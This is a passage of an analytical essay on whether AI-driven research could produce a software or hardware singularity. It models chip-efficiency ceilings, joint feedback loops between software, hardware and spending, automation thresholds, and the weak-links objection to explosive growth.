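Landauer's bound applies only to operations that destroy information, so it doesn't limit reversible circuits, which keep enough information to reconstruct their inputs. In practice, designers would combine reversible circuits with adiabatic switching, which charges wires gradually and recovers most of the energy instead of losing it as heat. Sandia National Laboratories (2023) concluded that CMOS chips could improve by orders of magnitude beyond conventional limits, but only if designers applied both principles aggressively.

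The drawback of reversible computing is that it saves energy by running slowly. Chips that switch ten times more slowly lose about a tenth as much energy per operation, but a developer then needs about ten times as many of them to do the same work per second. At the H100's prices, the developer would spend an extra $270,000 on chips to save $2,700 on electricity. Reversible computing could therefore enormously raise the limit on computation per joule without helping a developer with a fixed budget, unless chips first became very cheap.

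Optical links would reduce the energy lost in wires. Eliminating that loss completely would raise the central estimate in the model of conventional chips about fourfold, which adds two doublings. Optical processors are harder to build. The essay *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* notes that optical components are 10 to 100 times as large as transistors and that start-ups have turned from optical computers to optical links. It still describes optics as the most promising alternative, because one beam can carry many signals at once.

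Another option is to compute inside the memory. Fetching a bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules, over 30 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) makes this energy use a main target of a plan to improve AI efficiency 1,000-fold in ten years. That goal includes gains from better AI models, so it doesn't conflict with a 200-fold ceiling for chips. Computing in memory may also be necessary just to reach that ceiling, since Ho and colleagues counted mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits.

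The essay on semiconductors argues that any alternative is unlikely to replace conventional chips, because many people have tried for decades without success. It predicts that progress will end in perhaps 30 years. But this record covers only human researchers, so it is weaker evidence about a hardware-only singularity, in which far more research would go into the same problems.

### How a ceiling lowers the returns

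The Jones equation with constant exponents puts no ceiling on A, even when r is below one. Adding a ceiling requires r to fall as A approaches it.

Acceleration always ends before the technology reaches its limit, however high r was at the start. The growth rate is positive before the limit and zero at it, so it must fall as A rises over the last stretch. In the fully automated loop, that happens only when r is below one. We cannot tell where acceleration will end from an r measured far from the limit, such as the one for 1971 to 2014.

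### A hardware singularity with a ceiling

In the earlier example with λ = 1 and β = 0.2 (an r of 5), the first doubling of hardware quality takes two years and each later one takes 0.57 times as long as the last. Two years is close to the current pace, since Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. Without a ceiling, the singularity comes after 4.7 years. The ceiling of a 200-fold gain is 7.6 doublings away. If r stays at 5 all the way, quality reaches it after about 4.6 years, less than a month before the singularity would have occurred.

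By then, quality would be doubling about every two weeks, which is far too fast for chip plants. If manufacturing delays mean that each doubling takes at least a year, the first takes 2 years, the second takes 1.15 years, and each later one takes 1 year. Quality then reaches the ceiling after about 8.8 years in total.

The table repeats the calculation with higher ceilings. The last row is an arbitrary figure to represent a much better kind of computing.

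| Ceiling | Doublings | Time to reach it | If no doubling takes less than a year | If every doubling takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 times (conventional chips, per joule) | 7.6 | 4.6 years | 8.8 years | 15 years |
| 2,300 times (the same chips, free, per dollar) | 11.2 | 4.7 years | 12.3 years | 22 years |
| 70,000 times (Landauer's bound) | 16.1 | 4.7 years | 17.2 years | 32 years |
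| 1 billion times | 29.9 | 4.7 years | 31 years | 60 years |

If doublings can become arbitrarily short, a higher ceiling takes almost no longer to reach. If each doubling takes at least a year, growth becomes exponential after the first three years, and each extra doubling below the ceiling adds a year. This minimum doubling time then determines how rapid the growth is, and the ceiling determines how long it lasts.

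Keeping r at 5 until the ceiling is a generous assumption. Forethought's model of software has r fall by an equal amount with each doubling and reach zero at the ceiling. If hardware follows the same pattern with a 200-fold ceiling, r falls below one after a 69-fold gain. The growth rate then peaks at about 13 times its initial level, compared with 69 times if r stays at 5. Without a minimum doubling time, a 100-fold gain takes 5.0 years instead of 4.6, so the total time changes much less than the peak growth rate.

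Ord suggests instead subtracting a dampening term that starts out tiny and grows to dominate. A simple version multiplies growth by (1 − A/ceiling), as in the logistic curve of population growth. In this example, the growth rate then peaks after an 89-fold gain. Under both methods, acceleration could continue for most of the way to the ceiling if r really starts at 5. But if past progress has already lowered r to 2, Forethought's method gives acceleration only up to a 14-fold gain.

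### The room left in software

Software may have much more room. By Forethought's estimate, it could still improve between a millionfold and 10^16-fold after full automation. Part of that is the gap between AI training and human learning: training the first automated researchers might take 10^28 operations, compared with an estimated 10^24 for a human lifetime. For the rest, Forethought multiplies several rough guesses about how far AI systems could surpass human learning:

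| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Learning from far more data than a person sees | 10–100,000 times |
| Learning only from relevant data | 3–10 times |
| Better data | 3–300 times |
| Escaping the physical constraints on brains | 3–100 times |
| Combining the advantages of different people's brains | 3–10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3–30 times |
| Better coordination between AI systems | 3–10 times |

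The largest item comes from a rule of thumb that a language model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but, at one observation a second, takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years. If this rule applied to brains, a model could match a brain using 10,000 to 100,000 times less training computation, but brains may follow a quite different rule.

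The product of the gains in the table ranges from about 10^4 to 10^14. Forethought lowers the upper figure to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap.

There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. They imply gains much larger than any in the history of AI, as Forethought acknowledges. AI systems may also use up many of the easier improvements before full automation. Erdil and Barnett, whom Forethought cites, doubt that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms.

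Some parts of software are already close to their limits. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, compares the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019, about $43,000 to $50,000, with the $672 it took to reproduce the model in 2024. Cheaper hardware accounts for about a factor of 10 and fewer operations for about a factor of 3. That leaves only a factor of two or so for everything else, including code that makes better use of the chips. Gundlach suggests that such improvements may have mattered more in the past, and that there was less room for them by 2024.

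The software and hardware figures also measure different things. The software estimate is of how much more a developer could get out of a fixed amount of training computation. It doesn't mean that a developer could train today's models with 10^16 times less computation.

Even if software has this much room to improve, its acceleration need not last longer than hardware's. Under Forethought's rule, if software starts with an r of 1.2 and a ceiling 10^11 times above its starting level, progress accelerates only until software has improved about 70-fold. Hardware with a starting r of 5 and a 200-fold ceiling stops accelerating at almost the same gain. After that, hardware can improve by only another factor of three, while software could improve by a factor of more than a billion, although ever more slowly.

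### Whether "singularity" is the right word

The word "singularity" is misleading for conventional chips. The 200-fold rise in the example is about what 15 years of ordinary progress would bring, and the rise takes almost nine years if no doubling can take less than a year. A hardware-only singularity that stopped at the limits of CMOS would be much faster but much smaller than the roughly two-million-fold rise in the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014.

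But a finite rise in efficiency could still have enormous consequences, because these chips would be running AI researchers. If a developer could run a million AI researchers at the start, a 200-fold gain would let it run 200 million on the same power supply.

Larger gains would also change what each system could do. Forethought cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold rise in effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many AI systems, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments might then have to deal with new weapons of mass destruction and other hard-to-reverse developments in rapid succession, even if no quantity ever became infinite.

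An intelligence explosion could stop well before the limits of intelligence itself, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Ord warns that people sometimes assume otherwise and imagine that an explosion would produce a perfect reasoner. Different explosions could therefore end at very different levels of ability.

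## When software and hardware improve together

The software-only and hardware-only cases each assume that the other technology stays fixed. In practice, better software gives chip companies more AI researchers, and better chips give software developers more AI researchers too. Progress can therefore accelerate even if each feedback loop would slow down on its own. There is a third feedback loop if AI raises economic output and some of that output is spent on more chips.

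### Two technologies that help each other

Davidson and colleagues model a network of technologies in which progress in one speeds up research in others. The simplest version has two:

growth rate of S = constant · H^p · S^(−β_S)

growth rate of H = constant · S^q · H^(−β_H)

S is the efficiency of AI software and H is hardware quality. The exponents p and q are the spillovers. They measure how much the level of one technology raises the growth rate of the other. Progress in both technologies accelerates if

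p · q > β_S · β_H

Suppose both β values are 0.5, p is 0.8 and q is 0.4. If hardware stays the same, software growth falls as improvements get harder to find, and hardware growth likewise falls if software stays the same. When hardware quality doubles, though, software can double 1.6 times (0.8/0.5) before its growth returns to the old rate. Each doubling of software allows 0.8 doublings of hardware (0.4/0.5). One doubling of hardware therefore leads to 1.28 more (1.6 × 0.8), so progress speeds up, even though q, the spillover from software to hardware, is smaller than β. If q were 0.3, the product of the spillovers would be 0.24, just below the product of the β values (0.25), and both technologies would slow down.

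Cunningham and colleagues explain that for a larger network with many overlapping loops, the test is whether the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix exceeds one. Each entry in the matrix is the percentage change in one technology's annual progress when another technology rises by 1%. The eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the loops, and is 1.07 in the two-technology example.

### When AI does all the research in both fields

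With full automation, each technology speeds up its own research as well as the other's. A fixed budget then runs a number of AI researchers proportional to S · H, so research effort grows at the sum of the two growth rates. On a steady growth path, software grows r_S times as fast as effort and hardware r_H times as fast. The growth of the two technologies therefore replaces the growth in effort that produced it if r_S + r_H equals one, and more than replaces it if

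r_S + r_H > 1

If software and hardware each have an r of 0.6, growth would slow if only one improved, but their combined r of 1.2 is high enough for growth to accelerate when both do. Suppose λ is 0.6 for both and each technology initially doubles every year. Either one alone would improve about ninefold in five years. If both improve together, each improves about 370-fold in five years, and the model reaches a singularity after 7.2 years.

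A ceiling on hardware would end this acceleration. If chips can improve only 200-fold, they reach that limit after 4.7 years, when both technologies are growing at almost three times their initial rate. After that, only software improves, and because its r is 0.6, its growth rate falls, returning to its initial level once software has improved about 2,800-fold.

The need for computing to run experiments could also weaken the joint loop, though less than it weakens the software-only one. Suppose extra AI researchers cannot make up for a shortage of this computing. Software effort then grows only as fast as hardware quality, and the condition for acceleration becomes r_H · (1 + r_S) > 1. If both values are 0.6, the left side is 0.96 and progress slows down. If r_H is 5, the left side is far above one. Growth in computing therefore largely answers the most serious objection to a software-only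 singularity, provided that the hardware loop is strong.

### How output pays for more chips

So far we have assumed a constant budget for chips. But AI systems that do useful work raise output, and companies can spend some of the extra output on chips. More chips run more AI systems, which raise output again.

This spending loop needs no research. Cunningham and colleagues note that it could accelerate AI progress merely by raising output, which pays for more data or computing power for training. "Output" can also mean a single AI company's revenue. A company whose models improve earns more and can buy more chips at market prices, long before AI visibly affects national income. Cunningham and colleagues consider such effects already evident, but expect the loops through the whole economy to be slower than the research loop.

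Higher spending contributes more to the growth of AI computing than better chips do. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about their model, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. Performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 1.7 years, which accounts for about a third of that growth. The rest comes from companies buying more chips. Their spending has grown far faster than the world economy and cannot do so indefinitely, so a lasting feedback loop has to rely on AI making the economy itself larger.

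### The full condition

The full model of Davidson and colleagues includes all of these loops and covers cases where AI does only some of the work. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks done by AI and tasks done by people. If AI does 20% of the tasks in a field, doubling AI labour then raises total effort in that field by about 15% (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15).

The amount of AI labour is software efficiency times hardware quality times spending on chips. A doubling of AI labour can lead to further doublings in four ways:

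- **Output.** AI systems produce goods and services, and a constant share of output goes into chips. Labour earns about 60% of income, so if AI did all the work, doubling AI labour would directly give 0.6 doublings of output. The extra output also pays for more machines and buildings, which raise output further. The total is 0.6 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …), which is exactly one doubling.
- **Software research.** Each doubling of effort gives about one doubling of software efficiency, since the model uses an r of about 1.
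- **Hardware research.** Each doubling of effort gives five doublings of hardware quality.
- **General research.** This is research that raises productivity in the rest of the economy, and its r is only 0.32. Higher productivity also leads to more investment in machines and buildings, so dividing by the labour share gives a total effect of 0.53 doublings of output.

If a stands for the automated share in each field, growth becomes explosive when

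a(output) + r(software) · a(software) + r(hardware) · a(hardware) + r(general) · a(general) / labour share > 1

With these values, the condition is

a(output) + a(software) + 5 · a(hardware) + 0.53 · a(general) > 1

Automating all production but no research brings the sum to exactly one, and automating any research as well pushes it above one. Automating all general research and nothing else brings it only to 0.53. Trammell and Korinek reviewed earlier models and similarly found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research might not.

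Automating part of hardware research counts five times as much as automating the same share of output. The source's column gives a factor of about ten, but that is closer to the ratio between hardware research and general research.

### How much automation is enough

The first row of the table gives the thresholds calculated from these values. The other rows use different returns to software and hardware research.

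| Returns to research | Software research only | Hardware research only | Both | All sectors equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software 1, hardware 5 | 100% | 20% | 17% | 13% |
| Software 0.8, hardware 5 | not possible | 20% | 17% | 14% |
| Software 1.3, hardware 5 | 77% | 20% | 16% | 13% |
| Software 1, hardware 2 | 100% | 50% | 33% | 22% |
| Software 1, hardware 0 | 100% | not possible | 100% | 39% |

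A software-only singularity is possible if software's r is 1.3 but not if it is 0.8. The same difference moves the threshold for all sectors by only about one percentage point, so most of the uncertainty described in the section on software estimates matters little once AI also does a substantial part of hardware research.

The returns to hardware research matter much more. The r of 5 is a historical average, and current returns may be lower. With an r of 2, the threshold for all sectors rises from 13% to 22%. In the last row, chips have reached a physical limit and stopped improving. Explosive growth is still possible, but only if AI does about 39% of the work in all sectors, because the loop then depends on software and on buying more chips of the same quality.

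These percentages refer to work that people do today, and include only tasks where more AI labour can keep adding to output or research. An AI tool that speeds up a chip designer by a fixed amount doesn't count, because running a thousand copies of it would not speed the designer up any further.

Anthropic reports that AI systems complete 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, which gives a rough idea of how far the sum is from one. If AI did the same share of all AI software research and nothing elsewhere, the sum would be 0.26. AI systems would then have to do about 15% of hardware research to bring it to one.

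Growth also rises well before the threshold. In their column, Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the long-run growth rate of output. As the sum approaches one, each round of growth leads to another almost as large, so a little more automation has a large effect.

### How soon a singularity would come

Davidson and colleagues also simulate how long it would take to reach a singularity. If AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the singularity comes in about six years. If AI does the same share of work in every sector, it comes in 16 years when that share is 15% and in 9 years when it is 20%.

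The 5% adds 0.33 to the sum, so software research needs an r of 0.67 instead of 1. Most of the central estimates of r for software are above 0.67, including the 0.83 for chess programs.

The size of the sum is a poor guide to timing. It is 1.33 in the six-year case and 1.51 with 20% automation everywhere, which takes three years longer. This is probably because software already improves much faster than the rest of the economy, so a loop that runs mainly through software starts faster. According to the paper, when the sum is near the threshold, output could take many decades to reach infinity even though growth was already accelerating.

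Six years is probably too short even if the estimated returns are right, because the model has no delay between discovering an improvement and using it. If new chips take about three years to get from discovery to a data centre, half of the six years would pass before the first AI-designed generation was in use. The hardware loop would contribute little until then, and if r for software were 0.8, software progress would slow down at first.

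### The weak-links objection

The model's most important assumption by far is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. If it is lower, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) make this objection in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and call such tasks "weak links". They use an elasticity of 0.3. As evidence, they note that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, the share spent on computers would have held steady or risen.

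Jones and Tonetti's history of automation allows another check. By their estimate, machines did 33% of tasks in the US private sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the share left to people fell from 67% to 19%. If the elasticity were 1 and all tasks were equally important, labour's share of income would have fallen in proportion, from 65% to about 18%. It fell only to 58%. If the history is roughly right, this is strong evidence against an elasticity of 1 across the whole economy. But Jones and Tonetti produced the history by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement".

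They also calculate how much output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of national income and σ is the elasticity of substitution, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies this formula to software, which makes up about 2% of US output, and to all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third.

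| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

These gains are surprisingly small, but they exclude the extra output from displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks. They also exclude research by AI systems, which could raise productivity in those tasks or automate them.

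Jones and Tonetti add research in a second model, where automation leads to more ideas and ideas lead to more automation. Growth accelerates, but slowly. If the private sector continues to automate at its historical pace, about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, about 4.2% a year, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people always have to do some of the essential tasks.

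In both versions, the acceleration depends on how fast machines take over the tasks people still do. The model has its own measure of total returns, with a threshold of one, and the fast version's value is about 2. The explosion still takes roughly 40 years, because weak links limit output until machines have taken over the last of them.

These figures come from a preliminary March 2026 version, and Jones has since presented a somewhat faster scenario. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes a talk and paper in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 if all industries progress like Moore's law. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because automation could come earlier than Jones assumes.

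Slow growth would not necessarily mean low risk. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make some dangers arrive sooner, because damage to one link can disable the whole chain. An AI system that was superhuman only at software engineering would add little to output, but someone could use it to attack the financial system.

### How fast automation has to advance

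Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important but argue that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. If the share of automated tasks stayed fixed, they write, a growing stock of AI workers would contribute less and less, and the acceleration would die out.

The required speed follows from the same formula for combining tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, the contribution of AI labour relative to human labour is proportional to

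(automated tasks / unautomated tasks)² ÷ (AI labour / human labour)

If AI labour doubles relative to human labour and the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks stays the same, AI's relative contribution halves. To keep that contribution constant, the task ratio has to rise by a factor of √2. If AI labour doubles every year relative to human labour, the task ratio therefore has to double every two years. Starting from half of all tasks, AI would have to do 67% after two years, 80% after four and 97% after ten.

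A lower elasticity makes the requirement stricter. At Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, the ratio has to halve about every 17 months, but at 0.9 it has to halve only every ten years. At 1, the automated share does not have to rise at all, which is why Davidson and colleagues could state their main condition in terms of fixed shares.

Past automation was much slower. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for the private sector, the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks halved about every 23 years between 1950 and 2023. Faster automation may still be possible, since the machines of that period could not learn new tasks by themselves. But anyone forecasting explosive growth across the economy has to assume that automation will be roughly ten times faster than in the past.

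The requirement also gets harder to meet as growth accelerates, because it applies to each doubling of AI labour, however quickly that doubling happens. If AI labour doubles every month, the ratio has to halve every two months. Any task that takes years to automate, for instance because someone first has to build and test a robot, would then become a bottleneck.

Automation of AI research itself may be able to keep pace with the growth in AI labour. Tadepalli's capability estimates imply that the human-only share of research tasks halves roughly every three months. At recent growth rates of computing and software efficiency, AI labour doubles about three times a year, so with an elasticity of 0.5 the ratio needs to halve only every eight months. But these estimates rest on few tasks and don't cover fabrication plants or the rest of the economy.

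The low thresholds of 13% to 20% depend mostly on hardware research, which has by far the largest weight. Much of that research happens in laboratories and fabrication plants, and there is no comparable measurement of how quickly AI is taking it over.
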